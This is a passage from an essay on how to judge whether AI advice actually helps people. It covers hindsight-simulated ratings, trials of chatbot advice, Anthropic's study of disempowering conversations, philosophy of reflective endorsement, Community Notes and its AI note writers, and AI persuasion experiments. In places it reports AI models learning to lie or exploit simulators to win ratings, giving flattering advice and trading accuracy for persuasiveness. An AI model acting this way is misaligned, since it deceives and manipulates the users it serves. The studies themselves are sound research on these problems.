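| Satisfaction after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returns | 64% | 23% |

A company that collected only immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the chatbot trained on hindsight ratings. Immediate ratings correlated with true utility for that chatbot, but showed no significant correlation for the one trained on immediate ratings. How well a rating form measures the usefulness of advice can therefore depend on how the adviser was trained.

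The advice in this study was relatively easy to judge in hindsight because the purchases were imaginary, the participants had not chosen their own requirements, and a table recorded the features that determined whether a purchase was suitable. Few people who ask whether to leave a job have a comparable record to check the advice against.

### What the simulator leaves out

A simulator that is independent of the adviser can still be wrong. Suppose it wrongly gives the television above an 80% chance of having 8K. A purchase is then worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 in the simulation, so the adviser gets a higher reward for persuading the customer to buy, even if it has to lie. Training can therefore teach the adviser to exploit the simulator's mistakes, even though the adviser can't cause them.

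The original problem can return when the simulator omits a consequence. Suppose the television tends to break after three years, but the simulation ends soon after delivery. In Liang and colleagues' method, the rater considers both the conversation and the simulated outcome, but her only information about durability is what the adviser said. If the adviser promises that the set will last ten years, nothing in the simulation contradicts the promise, and it may improve the rating. The utility measure would miss the poor durability too, because it covers only the stated requirement and the price.

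Hindsight also doesn't always reveal bad advice. In the human study, people who bought nothing got no new information before their second rating. If a chatbot had talked them out of a good purchase, it would have reduced their utility, but they would have had no reason to lower their rating.

Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture complicated chains of events over a long period. For example, a simulator used to evaluate career advice might predict salaries fairly well but leave out the new job's effect on a marriage. Hindsight simulation is most convincing for advice whose main consequences are easy to list and appear soon.

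### A trial of real advice

For *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), the UK government's AI Security Institute recruited 2,302 people from a representative UK sample to talk to GPT-4o, then a popular model, for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, in one of eight versions of the conversation. A randomly chosen control group talked about hobbies or interests. About 95% of participants returned two to three weeks later.

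By the follow-up, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. The rates were above 60% even for advice that an AI evaluator classed as high-stakes. But their reported well-being was no better than the control group's. Immediately after the conversation, it was 0.09 lower on a combined score from several questionnaires (95% interval −0.15 to −0.03), and at the follow-up the difference was −0.02 (−0.07 to 0.04). The two groups also gave similar answers when asked whether the advice they followed had made them feel better.

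Without a control group, the results would have looked much more encouraging. Among people who had discussed a problem, those who followed the advice improved by 0.11 more than those who didn't, but in the control group, who had talked about hobbies, the difference was 0.17. People who follow advice may simply be more motivated to change their lives, or more inclined to give the answers they think researchers want.

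The trial doesn't show that AI advice is useless, because the control group had also talked to a chatbot. It gave them suggestions about hobbies, which 59.5% of them reported following. General well-being after three weeks is a crude measure of whether advice was good. Someone who takes sound advice to retrain as a nurse may be tired and short of money at first, but glad of the decision five years later. The trial also tested only one conversation per person, with a model that is now old, and a filter replaced replies that it flagged as harmful.

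The chatbot's access to personal information made a small difference. It raised the share of people who followed the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%, and well-being at the follow-up was 0.05 higher than with advice that wasn't personalised (0.01 to 0.08). But personalised advice did no better than talking about hobbies.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a newer trial at Google DeepMind, had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot once a day for five days. Some chatbots remembered earlier conversations, some had a summary of a questionnaire the user had completed, and some had neither. Repeated use affected how competent and useful users found the chatbot, and how close they felt to it, more than personalisation did. Ratings may therefore change over several days because users are growing familiar with the chatbot rather than because the quality of its advice has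 changed.

None of the trial's five research questions covers whether anyone's relationships improved. That would be hard to establish from users alone, because relationship advice also affects other people, who don't get to rate the conversation. Akbulut and colleagues cite experiments by Cheng and colleagues in which flattering advice made people less inclined to act considerately in a conflict.

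### Ratings and regret in ordinary use

In *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic compared ratings with signs of harm in users' conversations with its Claude models. The study looked for *disempowerment potential*, the risk that a conversation would lead someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that are not authentically their own, or act in ways that don't fit their values. In 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, the most common severe form, a risk of distorted beliefs about reality, appeared in 0.076%. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%.

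The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs up than average. But when a conversation showed that the user had actually acted against their values, or adopted a judgement that wasn't their own, the share was well below average. These conversations often contained signs of regret. For example, some users sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted, then came back to say "it wasn't me".

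This fits the shopping experiments, in which people were satisfied until they saw the consequences. However, the data cannot show how the same users would have rated different answers, and people who choose to rate a conversation may be unusual. A Claude model also did the classifying. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale.

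Training on preferences doesn't necessarily make a model more disempowering. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, drew 32 answers to each, and selected among them using a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Selecting more strongly didn't substantially change the share of disempowering answers, so on these prompts the reward model neither reproduced nor corrected the tendency of users' ratings to favour such answers.

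The pattern of regret did not hold for false beliefs. When users had visibly adopted one, the share of thumbs up stayed above average. Some of them ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators, and most went on believing. If asked again a month later, they would probably give another good rating. A simulator could help only if it represented the truth, and the beliefs most often at risk of distortion were about what another person was thinking or feeling.

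## Predicting what people would endorse on reflection

If advice changes how a person judges, that person's later ratings are a poor check on it. Some philosophers and AI researchers prefer to ask what the person would approve of on reflection, and a few have proposed using AI systems to predict the answer.

### Liking a life one would once have rejected

Nora is 25, works for a homelessness charity and despises property developers. She joins one to pay off a debt. At 40 she builds luxury flats, enjoys the work and thinks her younger self was naive. Four different judgements of this life are possible:

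- Her *present preference*, at 25, is against it.
- Her *later satisfaction* with it, at 40, is high.
- Her *welfare* is how well the life goes for her, which may be worse than she thinks if the long hours are ruining her health.
- Her *reflective endorsement* is the approval she would give if she understood both lives and thought carefully about them.

The last of these is ambiguous, because Nora could start her reflection at 25 or at 40. Her approval at 40 can't settle the matter alone. In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or direct errors of logic. An altruist who knows this can predict that she would approve of egoism after reading it, and still wonder whether the book would enlighten or brainwash her. If approval afterwards were enough to justify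 a process, any process that changed people thoroughly enough would qualify.

Letting the 25-year-old decide has the opposite fault, because she may really be naive. Nora's years in the trade may have taught her that new flats lower rents elsewhere.

A usable definition therefore has to name a starting point and a process. We can ask whether Nora, starting from the values she holds at 25, would approve of the later life after learning certain facts and hearing certain arguments. Her change of mind counts in the life's favour if learning and argument alone would have produced it, but not if it required fifteen years of salary and flattery. In practice both probably contributed, and Nora may not know how much each did.

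### The ideal adviser

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, defined a person's good using an imaginary adviser. The adviser, A+, is the person, A, given complete knowledge of himself and his circumstances, a vivid imagination and flawless reasoning about how to get what he wants. In the passage quoted in *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007), Railton asks what A+ would want the ordinary A to want if A+ were in A's position. He asks this rather than what A+ wants for himself because A+ knows everything and so has no use for some things A might need, such as a map.

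Railton's own example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. His better-informed self would want him to want clear fluids instead. The approach works well here because Lonnie and his better-informed self both want him to feel better. Nora's adviser, by contrast, has to compare two lives in which she cares about different things.

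In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel argued that no single informed viewpoint can fairly compare every pair of lives. The adviser has to know what each life is like from the inside, and some lives depend on ignorance of the others. An adviser who knows modern city life can't experience an Amish life as someone who has never known anything else. The adviser could perhaps live each life in turn, with amnesia in between, and then remember them all, but it is unclear what personality the adviser would have at that point, or why that personality's preferences should decide.

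Connie Rosati made a similar objection in 1995, along with another that Norlin (1995) explains in a review of her article. An adviser who fully understands a person's options may need emotional capacities that the person lacks. For example, if a woman without empathy hurts her friends by listing their faults, her adviser has to empathise with them to grasp how much it hurts. The woman may not care what such an adviser wants, any more than a person who hates chocolate cares what a chocolate-obsessed version of himself would order. Rosati also doubted that the adviser could be a coherent person, because someone who could appreciate both a life of sympathy and a life of determined insensitivity would be too changeable to have a stable character that preferred either.

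Norlin replies that Rosati shows how hard it is to imagine such an adviser, but not that one is impossible. He also notes that her arguments apply only to advisers who know everything about the options. They don't rule out an account based on what a person would want if she knew all she is capable of knowing. This weaker standard is a more plausible target for an AI system, because people sometimes come close to meeting it and can then say what they think. It doesn't provide one final verdict, though, since people could always have learned a little more.

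L. A. Paul's book *Transformative Experience* (2014) raises the problem for people making their own decisions. People can learn what some experiences, such as having a child, are like only by having them, and those experiences also change what they care about. A childless woman can't imagine what being a parent would be like for her, and if she asks parents, their preferences have already been changed by parenthood. She could use statistics on how satisfied parents are, but Paul thinks that relying on them alone would mean setting aside her own point of view in one of the most personal choices she will make. Paul suggests that she ask instead whether she wants to discover who she would become. An AI forecast of whether she would later approve of her choice would be more specific to her than the statistics, but Paul's objection to relying on them alone would apply to it too.

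### Proposals to compute the judgement

In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, proposed *coherent extrapolated volition* as a goal for a very powerful AI system. The system would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. It would then act where those wishes agreed. In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he wants a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box B would get him what he wants, even though it overrides his request.

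Paul Christiano's version of *indirect normativity*, which he set out in 2012, has a similar aim but tries to state it mathematically. (The general idea of indirect normativity is to give an AI system a procedure for finding out what is valuable, rather than a list of valuable things.) It has three steps:

1. Use detailed measurements of a person's brain to pick out a mathematical description of how that person would respond to anything.
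2. Define a hypothetical world in which this person has a safe environment, an enormously powerful computer and as much time as they like.
3. Whatever goal the person finally writes down becomes the AI system's goal.

The AI system only needs to make good guesses about how this simulation would end, without anyone running it, much as a mathematician can have views about the result of a calculation too long to perform.

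A worry about Christiano's proposal is that a person alone with a computer for a million years might go mad or develop values we would find repellent. One reply is that they could proceed in small steps, changing themselves or their surroundings only in ways they already trust. Another worry is that the description picked out in the first step might match the brain measurements but not how the person would behave in an environment so unlike any they had lived in.

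Carlsmith asks the more basic question of who chooses the process. Yudkowsky's formula appeals to the person one wishes to be, but people have conflicting wishes about that. Asking them to resolve the conflict by ideal reflection is like telling a group that disagrees about voting systems to settle it by a vote under the best system. Any limit on the reflection also looks arbitrary. If ten copies of someone should think for a thousand years, why not a hundred copies, or a billion years?

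Yudkowsky's partial answer is that the system should hold back where people's extrapolated wishes conflict. That makes disagreement less dangerous, but if people disagree a lot, the system will have little to do. The other hope is that the choice of reflection process won't matter much because most reasonable processes reach the same conclusions. Carlsmith considers this possible, and he thinks there may be useful patterns even without full agreement. For example, very few versions of him would end up wanting to maximise the amount of helium.

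### When the order of arguments changes the conclusion

A process is *path dependent* if its result depends on the order of the steps. Suppose Ruth is deciding whether to leave a job she loves to care for her father. She will hear two accurate arguments, one about what children owe their parents and one about what people lose when they abandon their talents. Her score starts at 0, and is positive when she leans towards caring for her father and negative when she leans towards keeping the job. Each argument moves her score by 2 points, or by only 1 if it goes against the view she holds when she hears it.

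| Order | After the first argument | After the second argument | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents, then talents | +2 | +2 − 1 = +1 | Care for her father |
| Talents, then parents | −2 | −2 + 1 = −1 | Keep the job |

Both versions of Ruth have heard the same arguments, and neither has been deceived. Hearing the arguments again in the opposite order leaves them further apart. The Ruth at +1 hears about talents and drops to 0, then hears about parents and rises to +2. The other Ruth goes from −1 to 0 and then to −2.

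If every argument moved Ruth by 2 points, she would end at 0 in either order. But her smaller movement in response to an opposing argument may not be a bias that should be removed. Someone who has become convinced, for good reasons, that family duties come first should be less impressed by an appeal to her talents. On a factual question, we could test which way of weighing arguments gives more accurate answers. For values, Carlsmith asks what would count as a bias if there is no independent truth for it to distort.

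An AI system could at least report how much Ruth's conclusion depends on the order in which she hears the arguments. It might simulate her hearing them in a hundred fair orders and count how often she reached each conclusion. If 95 simulations reached the same conclusion, the order would hardly matter. If they split evenly, there would be no single answer to predict, and a system that gave one would mislead her. For this to work, the simulations would have to respond to arguments as Ruth does.

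Experiments with real people give mixed evidence on how much the process matters. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) measured people's policy views at the start, after a period of reflection and after a group discussion. Those who reflected with an AI guide changed their views by 0.73 points overall, versus 0.76 and 0.79 in the two comparison groups, and the direction of change didn't differ either. These are averages, however, and individuals could have ended up with different views.

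*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compared two kinds of reflection on the same 65 policy proposals. In a *deliberative poll*, a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups, questions competing experts and answers the same survey before and after. The other method was a ten-minute conversation with a language model, tested on 4,088 people. Across proposals, the average changes in opinion under the two methods were positively correlated. But the deliberative polls narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points, while the conversations left it about the same. The participants were different people, surveyed in different years, so the difference in method may not explain the whole contrast.

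### What the existing systems predict

In 2024 Brian Earp and colleagues proposed, but did not build, a *personalized patient preference predictor* for patients who can no longer speak for themselves. Developers would train a language model on a patient's emails, social media posts, medical records and earlier decisions, and doctors and relatives would use it to predict which treatment the patient would choose. Earp and colleagues argued for the system partly because people often make these predictions wrongly. In a 2006 review of 16 studies, David Shalowitz and colleagues found that relatives and other stand-ins correctly predicted patients' choices 68% of the time, judged against what the patients themselves said about hypothetical medical situations.

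Critics object that people's emails and posts are addressed to other people and may contain little about how they would want to die. This objection is hard to answer without a test, and a test on healthy volunteers would only show whether the system predicts what healthy people say about illness. Critics also argue that respecting a patient's autonomy means following a decision she made, and that even an accurate prediction is not a decision. This seems less damaging when the patient left no instructions, because relatives are then guessing too.

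Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) built and tested simulations of individuals. They interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each, gave each transcript to a language model, and had the model answer surveys as that person. On questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, the simulations matched people's answers about 69% of the time. When the participants answered the same questions again two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers about 81% of the time. The headline result of 85% is the first figure divided by the second.

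Adjusting for people's inconsistency makes sense if the aim is to predict survey answers, since no simulation can be expected to predict random slips. But if the aim is to predict what people would endorse on reflection, the adjustment can discard the most useful evidence. If a participant opposes a policy, thinks about it for two weeks and then supports it, the adjustment treats her change of mind as noise, although it may be the best sign of her considered view.

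Later tests of language-model "digital twins" have been less encouraging. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* compared twins' answers with those of the people they imitated, using 19 studies that were new to the twins. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation between their answers was only about 0.2.

Developers also build *user simulators*, which imitate people talking to a chatbot. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity*, had a language model write a description of a user from a real conversation, then had a simulator replay the user's part from that description. A language-model judge scored how faithfully the simulator reproduced the user's behaviour, from 1 to 10. Ten rounds of feedback on the descriptions raised the average score from 3.41 to 6.10. Each description came from the same conversation that the simulator had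 to reproduce. The score measures how closely the simulator behaves like the user, including any impatience or confusion, and doesn't measure what the user would think of the conversation a week later.

Researchers validate all these systems against what people said or did, not against what they would say after reflection. A simulation that perfectly reproduced Nora's views at 25 would reproduce her hatred of property developers. It could also generate a thoughtful speech in which she reconsiders, but its accuracy about her views at 25 would be no evidence that she would ever reach that conclusion.

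### Predicting a change of mind

On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and publicly mark any reply that changed their view. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, collected 3,016 pairs of replies in which one reply had changed the poster's view and the other had not. They showed the replies one at a time to eight language models and told each model to play the poster and judge whether the reply had changed its view.

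The models were wrong between 41% and 46% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Their judgments matched one another's much more than the posters'. Posters were more likely to change their minds when a reply brought in new material, while the models favoured replies that stayed close to the original post. Some of the apparent errors may come from the record, because a poster might ignore a good reply or never read it. Even so, a system that can't identify which argument changed someone's mind is unlikely to simulate years of reflection well.

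A deliberative poll would be a better test, because participants get balanced information and time to think. It could work as follows:

1. Researchers survey and interview the participants, and give the results to an AI system.
2. Before the deliberation begins, the system gives a probability for each answer that each participant might give at the end.
3. The participants deliberate, while a randomly chosen control group only answers the surveys.
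4. Researchers repeat the survey, score the forecasts with a proper scoring rule, and compare them with a forecast that simply repeats each person's first answers.

The comparison in the last step is essential because if 80 out of 100 participants keep their original view, repeating everyone's first answer is right 80% of the time without predicting anything about reflection. A survey six months later would show which changes lasted. The test is only partial, because a weekend of discussion is a proxy for careful reflection and participants may go along with their group.

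Much of the material for testing such predictions already exists. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) analyses three online deliberations with surveys before and after, some with control groups. For one of the three, the researchers could also link each group's transcript to its members' answers. Old deliberations are less convincing tests than new ones, though, because a model may have learned the results in training.

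The closest existing study is *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026). It used a 2017 deliberative poll in which South Korean citizens considered whether to finish building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The study used each of six language models to simulate 498 citizens, giving each citizen a real respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party. The simulated citizens read summaries of both sides' arguments and debated in groups of six for three rounds.

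Among real participants who took a side, support for finishing the reactors was 57.0% at the start, 59.3% after they had studied the issue and 59.2% after three days of deliberation. Support among the simulated citizens started between 29% and 89%, depending on the model. After the debates, a majority opposed finishing the reactors in all six models, and support was between 10 and 29 points too low. A prediction of no change would have been off by 2.2 points. When Jang and colleagues told the simulated citizens how their real counterparts had first answered, the errors shrank to between 5 and 16 points, mostly because the simulated citizens stayed on the side they were given.

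The debates seem to have contributed little. When the simulated citizens could see only their own earlier statements, they ended within 9 points of where they had ended after the debates. In another test, Jang and colleagues showed them an argument against their current position. Between 81% and 93% switched sides when the argument was labelled as their own earlier statement, and in every model an argument labelled as another participant's persuaded fewer of them than the same argument with no label. Models that respond to labels in this way could easily reach a conclusion through steps that the real person would never have taken.

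Prior information about the real poll's outcome doesn't explain the models' errors. All the models had it, but replacing the plant's name with a fictional one brought none more than 2 points closer to the real result. The comparison was unfair to the simulated citizens in other ways. Each was based on five facts about a person, whereas Park and colleagues used two hours of interview, and each received short summaries, whereas the real participants questioned experts. The organisers also did not release individual answers from the later surveys, so Jang and colleagues could compare only totals. Totals can stay steady while many people change their minds in opposite directions, and a predictor of reflective endorsement would have to get those individual changes right.

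## AI tools for improving what people believe

Predicting what someone would conclude on reflection is one way to help her. Another is to improve the information she reasons with and leave the conclusion to her, which is closer to what Christiano had in mind when he contrasted informing Bob with persuading him. To tell whether such a tool works, we need to say what better beliefs are. At least four qualities matter:

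- *Accuracy* is how close a person's beliefs are to the truth.
- *Calibration* is how well her confidence matches her record. If she is 70% sure of each of 100 claims, about 70 of them should be true.
- *Unaided discernment* is how well she can tell true claims from false ones without the tool.
- *Openness to correction* is how readily she changes her mind in response to good evidence, and only to good evidence.

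A person can have accurate beliefs, good calibration or the ability to tell true claims from false ones without having the others. Someone who asks a reliable chatbot about every headline may hold accurate beliefs but be unable to judge headlines when the chatbot is offline. In a quiz where half the claims are true, someone who gives every claim a 50% chance of being true is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which ones are true.

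A change of mind doesn't measure any of the four, because it can take a person towards the truth or away from it, and someone who yields to every argument is gullible. A fall in false beliefs can also mislead if people come to doubt true claims as well. Suppose a tool lowers people's average belief in false headlines from 40 to 25 on a 100-point scale, but also lowers their belief in true ones from 70 to 55. The gap is still 30 points, so they have become more suspicious without getting any better at telling true from false. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) cites experiments in which fact-checks and media literacy lessons reduced the credibility of factual information as well as false information.

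### How Community Notes chooses what to show

The largest working tool of this kind is Community Notes on X, formerly Twitter. Volunteers write short notes on posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to everyone only if it wins approval from people who usually disagree. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, set out the core of the method, which predicts each rating as

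predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

where

- μ is the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful
- i_u is how lenient rater u is
- i_n is how helpful note n is, apart from its viewpoint
- f_u and f_n are the viewpoints of the rater and the note, so their product is positive when the two match and negative when they clash.

A program counts the three ratings as 1, 0.5 and 0, and looks for the values of leniency, helpfulness and viewpoint that best fit all the ratings people have given. It has no data on anyone's politics, so it infers viewpoints from who has agreed with whom. It also penalizes large values, and according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), the penalty on leniency and helpfulness is five times the penalty on viewpoints. The program therefore attributes approval to shared viewpoints where it can, and only the rest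 to the note's helpfulness. X shows the note if its helpfulness, i_n, is at least 0.40.

For example, let μ be 0.2, let all raters be equally lenient (i_u = 0), and give left-wing raters a viewpoint of −1 and right-wing raters +1. Ignoring the penalties, two notes might score as follows:

| | Left-wing raters | Right-wing raters | Simple average | i_n | f_n | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
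| **Partisan note** | 90 people, averaging 0.9 | 10 people, averaging 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.3 | −0.4 | No |
| **Bridging note** | 50 people, averaging 0.7 | 50 people, averaging 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |

The partisan note has the higher average only because most of its raters came from the left. The formula attributes 0.4 of their approval to the viewpoint match (0.2 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.9), and the remainder is too low for X to show the note.

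### Whether agreement tracks accuracy

The formula has no term for truth. People who usually disagree may like a note because it is accurate, but they may also like it because it is politely worded or repeats a mistake they share.

Some evidence about the notes X does show is reassuring. Matthew Allen and colleagues examined notes about COVID-19 vaccines in 2024 and found 97% entirely accurate. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) found links to professional fact-checkers in 7% of English notes rated helpful but only 1% of those rated not helpful. Raters therefore seem to reward good sources to some extent.

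Misleading posts that don't get a note are a bigger problem. Wack, Warren and Alam (2026), in *The Laziness of the Crowd*, studied 2,250 posts about vaccines for which someone had proposed a note, and asked survey participants how hard each claim would be to check. X had shown a note on 9.3% of the posts judged easiest to check and 5.0% of those judged hardest. Contributors wrote just as many notes on the hard claims, but fewer people rated those notes. The people who did rate them were no more likely to call them incorrect, which suggests that others skipped them to avoid the work. The claims hardest to check also tended to be the most believable, so the claims most likely to fool people tended to be corrected least often. This looks like the streetlight effect again, although the study can't rule out every other difference between easy and hard claims as the cause.

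*Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025) points out that notes on contentious political issues rarely reach consensus, even when the evidence is clear. So although a displayed note is fairly good evidence that the note is right, at least on a subject like vaccines, the lack of a note is hardly any evidence that the post is accurate.

X's rules also prevent it from displaying notes that confirm a post is true. To see how much this matters, Wack and Warren collected 47,899 requests in which users asked Grok, X's chatbot, to check a post. Where Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51.4% of the posts true. Grok can be wrong, however. In an earlier study of 188 posts, an older version agreed with a professional fact-checker only 58% of the time, though the fact-checkers agreed with one another only 59% of the time. Still, if close to half of these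 users' doubts were misplaced, a system that can only warn people leaves a large share of their mistakes uncorrected.

Agreement is also better evidence when people judge independently. Since September 2022, X has let contributors write notes only if their past ratings tend to match the final outcomes. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that raters with the minority viewpoint moved towards the majority after this change. Among 1,202 people active before and after it, the correlation between how closely a note matched a rater's viewpoint and how they rated it fell from 0.79 to 0.53. Raters may have become fairer, but they may also have learned to guess what others would say, which would make their agreement weaker evidence. A before-and-after comparison can't fully separate these explanations.

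### AI note writers

In September 2025, X began to let AI systems propose notes. It kept to the division of labour in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025), in which people and AI systems both write notes but only people rate them. An early count in the Columbia Journalism Review credited eight AI accounts with 5 to 10% of the notes visible each day. By June 2026 a single AI writer was producing 52% of the notes X showed, according to Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. They work on Community Notes and built this writer, which operates in four steps:

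1. A model predicts which posts are likely to get a note that raters find helpful.
2. Two language models research the post and draft up to three notes each.
3. Other models pick the best drafts and reject any that raters would probably dislike. One of them checks whether the cited sources support what the note says about a post's images or video.
4. After submission, the system watches the ratings and deletes notes that seem unlikely to succeed, sometimes after only three ratings.

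The benefit is real if the notes are accurate. AI writers have helped raise the number of notes shown each day by 86%, and no human had proposed a note for 42% of the posts that displayed one. But Miller and colleagues measure approval, speed and reach, and do not report how many notes were accurate. Their system learned from raters' past preferences and picks posts and drafts by predicted approval, so Goodhart's law is a serious concern. It may also learn to avoid the hard claims that human raters neglect. The 97% figure for vaccine notes predates the AI writers, so it does not show whether their notes are accurate.

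In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Politically central raters scored the AI notes about 10 points higher on a 100-point scale, though the advantage was smaller among right-leaning raters. The AI notes also cited somewhat more reliable sources. Among raters who had reservations about a note, similar shares called the AI and human notes incorrect (24% and 23%), but more said the AI note wasn't needed (37% against 26%), often because the AI writer had taken a joke or an opinion literally.

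Raters approved the AI notes for their better sourcing and more neutral language, with no sign that they found fewer errors in them. Because raters can miss errors, a better test would have professional fact-checkers judge a random sample of notes without knowing who wrote them. The sample should include rejected notes to show whether approved notes are more accurate. This test becomes more important as fewer systems write more of the notes, because one dominant system can repeat the same mistake across thousands of posts.

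### What conversations with AI do to beliefs

Chatbots can change beliefs more directly. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against it over three rounds. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the chatbot's claims and rated 99.2% of them true. In a follow-up by Esther Boissin and colleagues (2025), similar conversations reduced belief whether participants thought they were talking to an AI or a human expert.

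These people's beliefs probably did become more accurate. However, the researchers had told the chatbot which way to argue, so the experiment doesn't show that AI conversation favours the truth in general. In a preprint from January 2026, Costello and other colleagues had GPT-4o argue for conspiracy theories as well as against them, and the chatbot was about as effective at raising belief as at lowering it. Telling it to use only accurate information greatly weakened its case for the conspiracies. That is encouraging because it suggests that such a rule can give the truth an advantage, but the advantage depends on whoever writes the instructions.

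Matthew DeVerna and colleagues (2024) measured whether fact-checks written by ChatGPT improved people's discernment, meaning their ability to tell true political headlines from false ones. The model correctly identified 90% of the false headlines, but its fact-checks did not significantly improve discernment, whereas fact-checks written by people did. Much of the harm came from ChatGPT's errors. Participants believed true headlines less when it wrongly labeled them false, and believed false headlines more when it expressed uncertainty about them. Newer models make fewer such errors, so the result may not hold for them. The study still shows that a tool's accuracy at spotting falsehoods is a poor substitute for measuring what its users believe.

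In 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people. The training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human experts. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, discussed it by text, and rated it again. AI moved their views 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen and researched the issues in advance and could win up to £1,000. In a later round, after the debaters had practised against the AI, it still beat them by 4.1 points. That advantage disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to human typing speed and message length.

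The AI seems to have won largely by making more claims, about 37 per conversation compared with 12 when it was slowed down. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the number of factual claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Participants were also bad at noticing errors, as the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that their partner had lied or made things up. False claims were as strongly associated as true ones with participants feeling they had learned a lot, so users' own reports are a poor measure of whether a chatbot taught them something.

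These results don't show that participants ended up with worse beliefs. The experiment measured agreement with policies, and some of the AI systems were more accurate than the human persuaders. The AI's influence had also fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 five to ten months later. But a developer who rewarded a model for changing people's minds would be training it to persuade, and would have no reason to expect that to improve accuracy.

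### Proposed tools and how to test them

In *Truthful AI* (2021), Owain Evans and colleagues proposed a truthfulness standard that would require AI systems to avoid "negligent falsehoods", which are false statements that a system should have known were likely to be wrong. Independent bodies could test systems before release and rule on complaints afterwards. Evans and colleagues recognise the danger that someone could capture those bodies and use them to enforce a political line. The standard covers only what a system states, so a chatbot could meet it and still mislead people through a one-sided choice of facts. The test of success should therefore be whether the chatbot's users have more accurate beliefs than people using an ordinary chatbot.

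Forethought's *AI tools for collective epistemics* describes tools that would help people see what is trustworthy, in the hope of making honesty pay. Forethought, a research organisation, presents them as design sketches. Each would need different evidence:

| Tool | What it would do | What would show that it works |
|---|---|---|
| **Community notes for everything** | Add context to misleading content anywhere online | Experts find the notes accurate, and readers judge content without notes at least as well as before |
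| **Rhetoric highlighting** | Flag persuasive but misleading sentences | Readers resist bad arguments without also rejecting good ones, whichever side makes them |
| **Reliability tracking** | Report how often a person's past claims proved right | The record predicts how accurate that person's new claims will be |
| **Provenance tracing** | Show where a claim came from | Readers trust well-supported claims more and badly supported claims less |
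| **Epistemic virtue evaluations** | Test AI systems for bias, flattery and manipulation | Users of high-scoring systems form more accurate beliefs than users of low-scoring ones |

Reliability tracking looks the easiest to test, because some claims, such as election forecasts, soon prove right or wrong. It could still mislead if commentators protected their records by making only safe predictions, so it should compare people on the same questions. Alimohammadi and colleagues have built a related prototype for Community Notes. The prototype gives more weight to raters whose ratings are consistent after adjusting for leniency and viewpoint, even if they often disagree with the majority. It predicted unseen ratings better than X's method did, but showing that it selects more accurate notes would also require comparing its selections with expert fact-checks.

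A single trial could measure all four parts of epistemic quality for any of these tools:

1. Researchers randomly give participants the tool, an ordinary search engine or nothing.
2. Participants state how likely they think each of a set of true and false claims is, including some that the tool gets wrong. Brier scores measure their accuracy, and comparing their stated confidence with how often they were right measures calibration.
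3. A month later, participants judge new claims without the tool, which tests unaided discernment.
4. Researchers show some participants strong evidence against one of their answers, and show others a persuasive but unsound argument. People who are open to correction should move much more in response to the evidence.

Steps 2 and 3 need claims that researchers already know to be true or false, so a good result would be only indirect evidence that the tool helps people think about what kind of society they want.

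## What language-model judges reward

Several of the experiments above used language models as judges instead of people. For example, one model rated the shopping advice in the hindsight experiments, and another scored the user simulators. The results depend on how well the judge can tell a good answer from one that only looks good.

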